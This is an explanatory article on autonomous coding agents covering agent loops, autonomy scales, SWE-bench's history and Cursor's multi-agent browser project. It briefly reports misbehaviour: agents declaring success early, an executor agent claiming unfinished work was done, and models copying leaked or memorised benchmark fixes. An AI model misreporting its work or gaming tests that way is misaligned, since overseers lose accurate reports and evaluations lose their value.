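# Autonomous coding agents: how far they set their own subtasks and work without a developer

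## What separates a coding assistant from a self-directed agent

Autonomous coding agents are programs that use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write and change software with little help from a developer. They grew out of coding assistants, which complete, explain or edit code when a developer asks, then wait for the next request. A coding agent reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop until it finishes a task. It is self-directed to the extent that a person gives it only a top-level goal, such as "build a web browser", and leaves it to break that goal into subtasks.

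Researchers roughly agree on the distinction. In *Assistance to Autonomy*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) reviewed 92 studies of agents in software development. They describe assistants as answering explicit prompts and going no further than the immediate output, while agentic systems break a goal into parts and pursue it over many steps. Many products now do both, so the difference is easier to see by following one request through each way of working.

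### One request, four ways of working

A developer might ask an agent to "add password reset to this site". The site needs a form where a user types an email address, a random token that expires and works only once, a place in the database to store the token, an email with a link, a page that accepts the new password, and tests. The request also leaves decisions open, such as how long the link lasts and whether the form reveals that an address has an account.

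With code completion, the developer does nearly all of this. She decides that the token comes first, opens the right file and starts typing a function. The tool proposes the next few lines, which she accepts or rejects, and she runs the result to see whether it works.

In a chat window, the developer can ask for more at once. The model will write the whole token function and, if she asks, list the remaining steps. But she has to copy the code into the project, run it and paste any error message back, so the work stops when she leaves her desk.

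A supervised agent searches the project for the login code, edits the files and runs the tests itself, while the developer approves its work. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the guide to the company's coding agent, lists several permission modes. In manual mode, the agent asks before it edits a file or runs a command. In a looser mode, it edits files without asking but still asks before running most commands. In plan mode, it explores the project and proposes a plan without changing the source code, so she can say at that stage that links should last an hour. She can interrupt the agent at any point.

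In an unattended run, the developer writes down the goal and leaves, and the agent works with no human input. Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval requests with a classifier that blocks risky actions. The developer's own work shifts to specifying beforehand what the site must do, then reading the changes afterwards and deciding whether to release them. During the run, the agent chooses how long the link stays valid, and she may never notice that there was a choice to make.

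### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, turns some of that text into actions and feeds the results back. For the password reset, one trip round the loop goes roughly like this:

1. Read. The agent looks through the project for the login code, the table of users and whatever already sends email.
2. Plan. It picks a next step, say a database table for reset tokens.
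3. Act. It writes the code for the table and runs the command that creates it.
4. Observe. The harness returns the output, perhaps an error because a column name clashes with an existing one.
5. Revise. The agent renames the column and tries again, or changes the plan if the error shows that the plan was wrong.

Anthropic's *Agent loop*, a guide for programmers, gives an example in which a developer asks for a fix to the failing tests in auth.ts. The model first responds with a tool call, a structured request for the harness to run the tests, and three fail. In its second response, the model calls tools to read the source file and its tests. In its third, it edits the source and reruns the tests, which now pass. Its fourth response is only text, a short report of the fix. Because that response contains no tool call, the harness ends the loop.

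In the basic loop, the working model ends the job by making no further requests. Developers can cap the number of passes or the money spent. Anthropic warns that without a cap, an open-ended prompt such as "improve this codebase" can run for a long time.

### From a goal to a list of subtasks

Task decomposition means splitting a goal into pieces small enough to do and check. The simplest result is a list, which for a password reset might be a token table, an email, a new-password page and tests. The list becomes a tree when a piece needs splitting again. The email, for example, might be split into a template, a call to the mail service and a rule for failed deliveries.

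The idea of splitting a task into parts and delegating them is much older than language models. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, traces it to reinforcement learning, where one early design had a "manager" program assign sub-goals to "workers". Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a later commercial version in which a lead agent breaks a job into pieces and delegates each one to another agent with its own prompt and tools.

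Some agents plan all their subtasks before starting, while others plan one step, look at the result and then plan the next. A full plan keeps the work coherent but fails when the project holds a surprise. Planning step by step copes with surprises but takes more computation. On data-handling tasks, Chen and colleagues report that a complete plan, revised only when needed, matched the accuracy of step-by-step planning with a half to a third of the text. Those tasks were well defined, and the result may not hold in an unfamiliar codebase.

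How finely an agent should split a task is also unsettled. *LEAD* (2026) studies long puzzles whose individual steps are easy and finds that decomposition is necessary for stable work. But the survey also cites evidence that elaborate decomposition can hurt, because the guidance given for a step no longer matches what the step requires.

An agent then has to keep to its plan throughout a long run. A model can take into account only a limited amount of text at one time, its context window, which gradually fills with the request, the files and the output of every command. When the window is nearly full, the harness replaces older material with a summary. Anthropic cautions that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. In the password reset example, the lost instruction could be that links last an hour. *The Horizon Gap* cites a study in which such summarising silently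 removed safety constraints, since a rule that has not come up for hours can easily seem irrelevant.

The usual remedy is to keep the plan in files, which the agent can reread at any time. *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* (Choi, 2026) describes an experiment at OpenAI, which makes the Codex agent. Choi gave Codex an empty project and a specification for a design tool, and it ran for about 25 hours without interruption and produced about 30,000 lines of code. Choi credits four text files with keeping the agent on task. The first contained the specification and a definition of "done", the second a plan made up of milestones with a check for each, the third instructions for working through the plan, and the fourth the agent's record of its progress and decisions. Choi calls the result testable but neither perfect nor ready for production. There was no comparison run without the files, so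 the claim that they helped rests on Choi's judgement.

Plan files have to be self-contained. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* says a plan must repeat every assumption it relies on, because the agent that executes it has no access to the conversation that produced it.

### Four questions to ask of any agent

Coding assistants and self-directed agents differ in who chooses the subtasks, how long the system works without human input, who notices and repairs failures, and who decides that the work is done. A system can be more autonomous in some of these respects than in others, so a single label like "autonomous" tends to mislead.

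Choosing subtasks is different from choosing the top-level goal, though the two are easy to confuse. An agent that is asked to add password reset and decides to build the token table before the email has chosen a subtask. It would have chosen a top-level goal if it had looked at the site, concluded that users needed password reset and started work without being asked. Scheduled agents can seem to choose their own goals. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) describes one that wakes every hour, checks a channel for bug reports and fixes what it finds. No one prompts it each time, but a person wrote the standing instruction, and the agent decides only how to carry it out.

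The length of an unattended run is simple to measure, but it is easy to read too much into it. A 25-hour run may include a lot of waiting for slow tests, and a run also gets longer when a developer just turns off approval requests. A time horizon is a different measure that rates agents by how long their tasks take humans.

Catching failures requires a verifier, which can be a test suite, a compiler, a reference program, another model or a person. The stop-and-fix rule in Choi's plan file required the agent to repair a failed check before starting the next milestone. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues conclude that checkable output is the main thing that makes agents usable. In their review, the most mature uses are in phases such as testing and maintenance, where a program can check the result. Only 13 of the 92 studies took place in industry, so this is mostly a pattern in academic prototypes.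 The password reset fits it reasonably well, though. An agent will quickly repair a page that crashes, but a link that never expires doesn't cause a crash, so it goes unnoticed unless somebody has written a test for expiry.

Companies that sell agents have answered the last question in several ways. In May 2026 Anthropic added a /goal command to Claude Code, which lets the developer state a condition such as "all tests in this folder pass". Each time the working model stops, a second, smaller model receives the condition and the conversation so far and judges whether the condition is met, not yet met, or impossible. If it is not yet met, the agent continues, with the second model's reason as guidance. Anthropic acknowledges that this design is limited because the second model does not run commands or open files, so its only evidence is the conversation of the agent it is judging.

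Anthropic's *Define outcomes* describes a stricter arrangement. The developer writes a rubric, and a separate grader scores the finished product against each criterion. The grader has its own context window, so the working agent's reasoning does not influence it. The agent gets three rounds by default and twenty at most. Anthropic reported that in its internal tests this raised task success by up to 10 percentage points over an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. The breakdown it published covers documents and slides, so it is less clear how much a grader helps with code.

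OpenAI's Codex also has a /goal command, but the working model itself marks the goal complete, according to OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*. It must first audit the work by comparing the objective with test results, benchmark output or other concrete evidence. The user can pause, resume or clear the goal, and running out of budget does not count as finishing. A separate judge is less likely to accept the working model's bad reasons for calling the work finished. Neither arrangement helps much if the completion condition is badly written, and in all three products a person writes or at least approves that condition.

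### Two scales of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by the role left to the user. At Level 1, the user is an operator who plans and drives the work while the agent helps on request. At Level 2, the user is a collaborator who shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over at any time. At Level 3, the user is a consultant whom the agent asks for preferences and direction. At Level 4, the user is an approver whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck, needs credentials or is about to do something consequential. At Level 5, the user is an observer with an activity log and an emergency off-switch. Suppose an agent is building a password reset feature and needs a key for an email service. A Level 4 agent stops and asks the user for the key, while a Level 5 agent keeps trying until it solves the problem or works around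 it.

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. They treat it as a design decision, separate from capability, and illustrate this by taking a single research request through all five levels using the same model, tools and computer. A very capable agent can operate at Level 1, and a weak one can operate at Level 5 if the task is simple enough.

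Hassan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Software Engineering*, instead model their levels on the car industry's levels of self-driving. The higher the level, the broader the instructions the system can handle.

| Level | What the person supplies | What the system produces | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every character | Nothing | A plain text editor |
| 1 | An edit in progress | The next few words of code | Autocomplete |
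| 2 | A planned change, such as the description of a function | A block of code | GitHub Copilot |
| 3 | A technical goal, such as "add a caching layer" | A plan of code changes, which it carries out | Claude Code, Codex |
| 4 | A mandate in one domain, such as "ensure the reliability of the payment service" | A list of technical goals | A frontier that the best models are starting to approach |
| 5 | A general mandate, such as "ensure all our systems are robust" | Mandates for any domain | None exists |

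The two scales define autonomy differently. Hassan and colleagues define it as the capacity to formulate one's own goals, and they call carrying out a plan towards someone else's goal "agency". Claude Code therefore belongs at Level 3 on their scale whether it asks permission for every edit or runs all night. On the five-role scale of Feng and colleagues, those two settings are several levels apart. Anyone can build a Level 5 agent on the five-role scale today by removing every control except the off-switch, while Level 5 on Hassan and colleagues' scale requires an ability that no system has.

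Hassan and colleagues are not entirely consistent here. Later in the same paper, they call an agent autonomous if it formulates the plan itself, which would cover an agent that only picks subtasks. The inconsistency may be hard to avoid. At their Level 4, an agent responsible for payment reliability might decide to add automatic retries, which is a subtask to the person who issued the mandate but a top-level goal to the agent that has to write them. The user-role scale seems more practical for judging what an agent may do unwatched, because it describes a setting that somebody can change. It doesn't cover how broad the instruction was, but the car-style scale does.

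### The arithmetic of long chains

Longer tasks are harder to complete because each step is another chance to fail. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and one failure ruins the task, then a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates that an agent with a per-step success rate of *p* can complete about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps with an overall success rate of *s*. For a 50% overall success rate, that gives 69 steps at *p* = 0.99 and 693 steps at *p* = 0.999. On a test of single steps, this tenfold increase in task length appears as a gain of less than one percentage point.

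Repairing failed steps has the same effect as making fewer errors. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the agent notices and fixes 90% of its failures, the success rate per step rises to 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.999, and a chain of 100 steps succeeds about 90% of the time. This is the main reason to include tests and verifiers in the agent's loop.

Attempts at repair can also introduce errors. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites experiments in which models changed correct answers to wrong ones when prompted to reconsider, and it recommends counting these new errors alongside the repaired ones. Even a low rate of new errors can outweigh the repairs. If the same agent fixes 90% of its failures but breaks 1% of its good steps, the success rate per step is 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.9891, and the chain succeeds about 33% of the time, slightly less often than it would with no checking.

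All of this assumes that steps fail independently and at a constant rate. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that he could fit agents' results in tests by the research organisation METR about as well as METR's own curve did by assuming a constant chance of failure per minute of human work. Under that rule, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. Ord took the fit as a hint that agents of the time recovered poorly from mistakes, but he later wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably do not have a constant failure rate.

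The revision may be overstated, because a mix of easy and hard tasks can look like improvement within a task. Suppose an agent never fails a step on half of all tasks and succeeds at 98% of steps on the other half. Its average is still 99% per step, but it completes about 57% of 100-step tasks, instead of the 37% expected if every step had a 99% chance of success. Its failure rate also falls at later steps, even though the agent itself doesn't improve, because the tasks it hasn't yet failed are mostly easy ones. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the usual curves of success against task length are not enough to distinguish improvement during a task from differences in difficulty between tasks. Ord had noted in a footnote to the first paper that differences in difficulty might explain the pattern.

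Zhao also ran four experiments on two open models, using a task in which every step could be checked. Asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which the short and long versions shared. Much of the effect came from the longer lists in the prompt. So the chance of getting a step right, *p*, can depend on the number of steps, *n*.

A model's earlier errors can also lead it to make more. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum, with every number and instruction supplied, and planted mistakes in the record of their earlier answers. The more mistakes a model saw in its history, the more it made at the hundredth round, and this happened with larger models too. Qwen3 models that reason in writing before they answer stayed stable even when the whole history was wrong. That is encouraging for agents built on such models, but maintaining a website is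 very different from adding numbers. A bad early decision about how to store tokens stays in the code however carefully the model reasons later.

Failures also tend to cluster. Chen and colleagues call the assumption that errors compound independently a "useful null model" and cite a simulation in which agents ran a vending-machine business over very long periods. The capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop and rarely recovered. These collapses had no clear link to how full the context window was. A 90% repair rate could therefore be an average of many runs in which the agent fixes nearly every error and a few in which it stops fixing them partway through.

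## AutoGPT and SWE-agent: two early designs

Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, released the open-source program AutoGPT on March 30, 2023. It was one of the first widely available programs to let GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a few weeks earlier, choose its own subtasks. A common complaint was that its runs fell into a loop and never recovered. In May 2024, researchers at Princeton University described SWE-agent, which had a nearly opposite design. It could search a real codebase, edit it and run the result, but every run began with a bug report or feature request that someone else had written.

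### AutoGPT's cycle

A user gave the 2023 version of AutoGPT a name, a role, a main objective and up to five goals, and the model divided these into smaller tasks. If the objective was a web page that compares headphones, the model might list three tasks: find reviews, collect prices and write the page. It would start the first task by requesting a web search. The harness would run the search and store the result, and the model would read it before choosing its next task. *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, a look at the code by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, describes the core loop as fairly simple. The agent had an initial prompt, a set of possible actions, a history of messages and a workspace for files and code.

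AutoGPT had to split any task too large for one tool call into smaller ones. The essay *On AutoGPT* compares this to recursive function calls, in which a program calls itself on smaller pieces of a problem until each is simple enough to do directly. The comparison also helps explain what went wrong. In a well-written program, each call ends at a defined point and returns a value that the rest of the program can rely on. When AutoGPT finished the subtask "collect prices", it had only the model's judgement that the list was complete and the prices were right.

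### Where AutoGPT's failures came from

In 2023 users reported that AutoGPT got stuck in loops, invented facts, lost context and ran up high bills. *Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2023) attributes the loops to AutoGPT's reliance on chains of its own thoughts, and adds that the agent could not tell when it was stuck or off task. Some developers blamed memory instead, since an agent with no record of finishing a subtask will start it again. On either account, the model's limitations started the loops, which continued because AutoGPT had no verifier. If "collect prices" had come with a test, passing it would have been a reason to cross the subtask off the list. Even a few lines of ordinary code that counted repeated commands would probably have stopped the worst loops.

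The model, GPT-4, could invent a price that appeared on no web page, and the harness would store it for later tasks to use. A verifier can't stop the model from inventing facts, but it can catch them before later tasks rely on them. This is often easy with code, because a call to a function that doesn't exist crashes as soon as the program reaches it, but verifying a headphone price requires checking the shop's page again.

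Lost context was also mainly a limitation of the model. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, blamed the finite context window for AutoGPT's tendency to "go off the rails". The bills resulted mostly from the other problems. For every 1,000 tokens (about 750 words), OpenAI charged at least 3 cents for input to GPT-4 and 6 cents for output. At those prices, a step that sent 4,000 tokens of history and got 500 back cost about 15 cents, so an agent stuck in a loop for a hundred steps wasted $15.

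*Multi-Agent Collaboration* proposes adding a supervisor agent to notice when the first agent is stuck. The supervisor should help with loops, because the repetition is visible in the record. It would help less with a false price unless it could check the shop's page itself.

Planning seems to have been easier than execution. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) tested other agents built on GPT-4. One was decent at breaking a task into subtasks, but the agents also made basic mistakes, such as trying to use an invalid command. The researchers ended a run when the agent kept issuing nearly identical commands, or when it considered the task complete, even if it had done nothing.

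### A test with hidden answers

SWE-agent's designers could measure their progress because they had tasks that a program could grade. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) drew these tasks from GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. It started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes) from 12 popular Python projects and kept the 2,294 that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request), and that came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it.

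For each task, the system gets the text of the issue and the repository (the project's files) as it stood before the fix. It must produce a patch, a set of edits to those files. The graders then run tests that the system has not seen, including a median of 51 that check whether older features still work. The average issue is 195 words long. The average codebase has 438,000 lines, and the human fix changes about 33 of them on average.

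In October 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. A keyword search picked files for it to read, and it wrote each patch in one attempt without running anything, so it wasn't working as an agent. At the setting that produced this score, the search found none of the right files in about two thirds of tasks. When the researchers supplied the right files, Claude 2 still solved only 4.8%.

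### Commands designed for a model

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) let the model find the files itself. They argued that language models need different software than human programmers do, and built a small set of commands for the model. Three commands search for file names or text, and they return at most 50 results because a long list would fill the context window. A file viewer shows 100 lines at a time with line numbers. An edit command replaces a range of those lines, and a linter, a program that looks for mistakes without running the code, rejects any edit that breaks the syntax. The harness also shortens the output of all but the last five commands to one line each.

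The researchers measured how much each piece helped on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks, using GPT-4 Turbo. The agent solved 18.0% of the tasks with the full set of commands, against 11.0% for the same model with an ordinary command line. Removing the linter lowered the score to 15.0%. With one search tool the agent scored 12.0%, below the 15.7% it scored with no special search. That tool displayed results one by one, and the agent tended to step through every result until it ran short of money or context.

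One repair that Yang and colleagues print in full concerns Requests, a Python library for sending web requests. A user had reported that the library turned the method b'GET', a string of raw bytes, into text that included the b and the quotation marks, so servers answered "404 Not Found". The issue named the file and quoted the faulty line. SWE-agent fixed it in ten commands:

1. It searched for sessions.py, found two copies and opened the right one, having recognised the other as a probable leftover from a build.
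2. It searched that file for the function in the faulty line and jumped to line 428.
3. It inserted a check that converts raw bytes to ordinary text first.
4. It wrote a short script that sent a request with a bytes method, ran it and got status 200, which means success.
5. It deleted the script and submitted the patch.

The patch passed the hidden tests, but a reviewer would probably have sent it back because it duplicated a helper function that the library already had and that the human fix used. The agent began by saying that it should reproduce the bug, but it wrote its script only after the edit. Since the script had never failed on the unedited code, its success was limited evidence that the edit had fixed anything.

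SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo solved 286 tasks, or 12.47%, on the full benchmark. The linter rejected at least one edit in just over half of all runs. An attempt at editing had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but this fell to 57.2% after one failed edit. Some of that drop may be because hard edits are more likely to fail at first. When the researchers had another model sort the unsolved Lite tasks by cause, 52.0% had patches that either didn't properly fix the issue or were too specific, problems a linter can't catch.

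### Devin's launch score

Two months earlier, the start-up Cognition had announced Devin, a commercial agent with its own command line, code editor and browser. In *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, Wu (2024) reported that the agent solved 13.86% of SWE-bench issues, "far exceeding the previous state-of-the-art of 1.96%". Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) describes the test conditions.

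| | SWE-agent | Devin |
|---|---|---|
| Date of report | May 2024 | March 2024 |
| Tasks | All 2,294 | A random 570 |
| Solved | 286 (12.47%) | 79 (13.86%) |
| Limit per task | $4 of model use | 45 minutes |
| Model | GPT-4 Turbo | Not named |

The gap between Devin and SWE-agent could be due to chance. With 570 tasks, Devin's score has a 95% range of roughly 11% to 17%, which includes SWE-agent's result. The comparison with 1.96% is also flawed, because the agent could run code and try again while the model had one attempt. Wu also wrote that all the other models had been told which files to edit, but that was true only of the 4.80% result, as the technical report explains.

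In another experiment, Cognition gave Devin the hidden tests along with the issue, and Devin's success rate rose to 23% on a sample of 100 tasks. Some of the gain came from better debugging, since Devin could run the test, read the error and try again. But some of the tests revealed requirements that the issue left out. One required an error message whose exact wording nobody could have guessed from the issue. Cognition noted in March 2024 that this made a perfect score impossible without the tests, and the same flaw later helped to discredit the benchmark.

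### What happened to SWE-bench

In August 2024 OpenAI tried to fix such problems with a subset of 500 tasks that human developers had checked, announced in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*. Scores on it rose quickly, and agents came to need less help from the harness. According to *Coding Agents*, an online survey of the field, a stripped-down successor called mini-SWE-agent solves more than 74% of Verified with about 100 lines of Python. This suggests that the models were much of what held back the 2023 and 2024 agents, though memorised answers may have contributed to the later scores.

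By February 2026 the best score on Verified was 80.9%, and OpenAI stopped reporting its own results. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests imported a function called get_annotation, which the issue never mentioned, so they rejected correct solutions that used another name. The audit found 82 flawed tasks in total, so at least about 16% of the whole benchmark was faulty. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate of 5–10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

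OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, it used a parameter that the issue did not specify, and its written reasoning named the later version of the software that introduced the parameter. In a separate probe, Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identification number and reproduced details of the issue and the exact code of the human fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another fix word for word.

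OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from the company Scale AI, but withdrew the recommendation less than five months later. The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published on July 8, 2026 according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*, estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken. If so, the best score must include at least a third of the broken tasks. Those tasks may have counted as solved because the tests were too lenient, which was one of the faults OpenAI found, or because models knew or had found the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro after some models copied fixes from the projects'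 change histories. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a first-hand account of an earlier independent audit, reports that 15–24% of the cases were unsolvable.

No single test has replaced the two. In November, Devin's maker, Cognition, announced a new model in *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) and reported results on five benchmarks, none of them a version of SWE-bench. On one, FrontierCode 2.0, the new model scored 41.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 47.3%. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses private company code so that solutions are not on the public internet. Claude Fable 5.1 led with 38.8% in September 2026, but the benchmark had only ten tasks. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) had working engineers write 100 new tasks and kept 76 secret. For nearly half of the tasks, the graders also had to correctly classify a set of control patches, including lazy and adversarial ones. In November,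 Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.7%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

AI companies also report results on their own private tests, which outsiders can't check. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that any published score, including one from a private test, should come with an audit of the tasks and a second score on any cleaner subset. That seems a modest demand, because both of OpenAI's reversals came after the scores had appeared in product launches.

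### Solving an issue and choosing one

Even a flawless SWE-bench would barely test whether an agent can choose what to work on, because every task in it starts with a problem that somebody has already noticed and described. In the Requests example, the user who reported the bug wasn't sure whether the fault lay in Requests or in the program calling it. A maintainer could reasonably have replied that callers should send ordinary text. SWE-agent never had to consider that, because the benchmark includes only issues for which the maintainers accepted a fix.

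One of the faulty tasks in Verified shows that the format leaves out an ordinary part of a maintainer's job, deciding which related issues to fix together. The maintainers of SymPy, a Python library for algebra, had fixed three related issues in a single change. The task described only one of them, but the tests covered all three, so models often made the requested repair and failed. OpenAI was right to call the test unfair, because the models had no way of knowing about the other two issues.

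Newer benchmarks leave more to the agent. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, the median request is 148 words long and the median reference solution changes 471 lines, so the agent has many more subtasks to choose. But an engineer still writes the request. Testing whether an agent can choose the request itself would need a different kind of verifier, because software tests that confirm a bug is gone can't show that it was the most useful one to fix that week. AutoGPT's users had the same difficulty on a small scale, since the agent had no test for whether another round of headphone reviews was worth the money.

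## Cursor's week-long attempt to build a web browser

In late 2025 Wilson Lin, an engineer at the AI code editor company Cursor, asked agents to build a web browser from scratch, a much more open job than fixing a reported issue. A browser has to read a page's code, work out where everything goes, draw it, and run any programs the page contains. Lin told the programmer Simon Willison that they chose a browser because it is very complex, but public standards specify it closely and anyone can see how well a page displays (*Wilson Lin on FastRender*, 2026). Cursor wanted to learn how to get many agents to work on one project, and never meant people to use the resulting browser, FastRender. Most of the early ways of organizing the agents failed.

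### One agent, then twenty

In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes starting with a single agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Lin had it write a detailed plan for a browser engine, then told it to "keep going" whenever it stopped. It wrote good code in small pieces, but it lost track of what it was doing, got stuck on complicated details and declared success far too early. Lin next had it map out the major pieces of work and the dependencies between them, and started agents by hand to do them in parallel. This was faster, but the results weren't much better, because the agents couldn't communicate with one another or give feedback on the project as a whole.

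Around this time Lin switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and later GPT-5.2, which followed instructions more precisely. One agent could now build a simple browser that ignored JavaScript, the language of most programs inside web pages. A complete browser would have taken a single agent far too long, so Cursor tried to find out whether ten times the computing power could produce ten times the useful work.

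In the first attempt, all the agents had the same role and shared one file, where each could see what the others were doing and claim a task. To stop two agents from claiming the same task, the harness allowed only the agent holding a lock to change the file. But agents held the lock too long, failed to release it, or changed the file without it. Twenty agents slowed to the throughput of one to three.

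A lock like this limits throughput even when every agent uses it correctly. If each agent needs the lock for half the time it spends on a task, two agents can keep the lock in constant use, and the other eighteen don't increase throughput. Cursor replaced the lock with a rule that an agent's change to the file would fail if another agent had changed the file since the agent last read it. That reduced the waiting, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the browser as a whole.

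### Planner, executor and judge

Cursor then gave the agents different roles. A planner laid out the approach and what the agents should deliver. An executor was responsible for completing the plan and assigned tasks to workers. When the executor finished, a separate judge decided whether the work was complete or needed another round. This solved many coordination problems, since one agent was responsible for the whole plan and each worker could concentrate on its own task. But every round took as long as its slowest worker, and a plan written at the start couldn't adapt to what the workers discovered. Some agents spent the rest of a round working in the wrong direction.

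The next version merged the planner into the executor, so the executor could revise its plans and start new tasks at any time. Cursor also removed the judge, because the agents seemed reasonably good at following instructions to the end. The executor then began to sleep at random, stop launching workers, write code itself and claim that the work was finished when it wasn't. Lin attributes this to the executor having too many jobs. It had to plan, explore the code, do research, hand out tasks, check on workers, review code, edit code, merge changes and decide when to stop. That seems plausible, but Lin gives no side-by-side measurements of the designs, and the models and instructions were changing too.

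### The final design

The final design assigns planning and coding to separate agents, called planners and workers. A root planner receives the user's instructions, assesses the current state of the project, and chooses tasks that would bring it closer to the goal. It receives no information about which worker picks up a task, or whether any worker has.

When a planner decides that its area can be divided, it creates a sub-planner that takes full responsibility for one part. Sub-planners can create their own sub-planners, so the parts of the project that turn out to be complicated get more planners.

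A worker has no information about the larger system beyond its own task. It works on its own copy of the project and can't exchange messages with other workers or other planners. When it finishes, it writes a single handoff, which the harness delivers to the planner that requested the task. The handoff covers what the worker did, any departures from the task, its findings, and any concerns or feedback. It arrives as a new message, so a planner that had treated its part as complete can fetch the latest code and plan more work.

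Agents therefore pass condensed information up the tree, and no agent has to follow everything. In the later article *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin suspects that this matters more than having many agents at once. A single agent on a big task has to keep both the overall goal and the current detail in its context window and tends to lose one of them, while a planner's context never fills up with compiler errors.

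Planners that run for days can still drift from their instructions. Cursor has its agents frequently rewrite their notes file instead of appending to it. Suppose a planner noted on Monday that the browser couldn't display tables, and a worker fixed this on Tuesday. If the planner only appends, the file will contain both the outdated note and the update, and the planner may act on the wrong one. Rewriting the file lets it delete the outdated note, although it may also delete something it needs later. Cursor also uses the usual automatic summaries and a standing prompt that reminds agents to check their work against the goal and question their assumptions.

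Cursor's two early accounts differ on whether anything judged the whole project. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, published in January 2026, describes a judge that decides at the end of each cycle whether to continue, after which the next cycle starts fresh. The February account of the final design mentions no judge. Cursor had also tried an integrator, an agent that checked and merged all the workers' changes, but removed it because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. After that, workers merged their own changes.

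### One feature, from goal to merged code

During the interview, Lin showed Willison a live run with nine planners and 111 active tasks that was building the browser's support for CSS, the language that controls how web pages look. The screen listed a planner for the speed of "selector matching" and a worker task to extend one speed-up to old web pages. The example below is based on those two entries and Lin's general description, but the details of the code and the handoff are invented.

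A CSS rule might make links inside a menu red. To apply it, the browser has to check whether each link on the page is inside a menu. A Bloom filter, a compact summary of the elements that contain the link, can often rule this out without a search. On some old pages, though, browsers treat "Menu" and "menu" as the same name, and a filter that treats them as different would make the browser wrongly skip the rule.

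1. The root planner has the goal of building the CSS part of the browser. It finds that matching is slow and creates a sub-planner for it.
2. The sub-planner reads the existing code and creates several tasks, including one to make the filter work on old pages.
3. A worker picks up that task. In its own copy of the project, it changes the filter to store all names in lower case for old pages, then runs the compiler and the tests.
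4. The worker merges its change into the shared code. If another worker has edited the same lines, it resolves the conflict itself.
5. In its handoff, the worker reports the change and adds a concern: another part of the browser compares names without converting them to lower case.
6. The sub-planner reads this, fetches the latest code and creates a task to fix the other part.

No person chose any of these subtasks or approved the change. The worker could find mistakes using the compiler and the tests, and it could consult the official web standards, which Cursor had placed in the project. To check how pages looked, the harness had earlier taken screenshots and had the model compare them with a correct sample. These checks would not necessarily reveal that matching speed was the wrong thing to work on that day.

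### A thousand commits an hour

The January article reports that the agents ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. Lin later said that they peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved changes to the project) an hour and made 10 million tool calls over the week. At the peak, about 2,000 agents were running, about 300 on each machine.

The peak wasn't typical. Willison put the project's total at nearly 30,000 commits, which averages fewer than 180 an hour even if all of them came from that week. In that case, each commit would have taken more than 300 tool calls on average.

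Cursor originally required the code to be completely correct before every commit, and the system stalled. Suppose one worker renames a function while another, on an older copy of the project, adds a call to it under the old name. Each change is correct on its own, but the combined code won't compile into a working program. Every worker that fetches the latest code now has the same error and can't commit its own work. Many leave their tasks to fix it and interfere with one another's repairs. According to Lin, a single typo could stall the system in this way.

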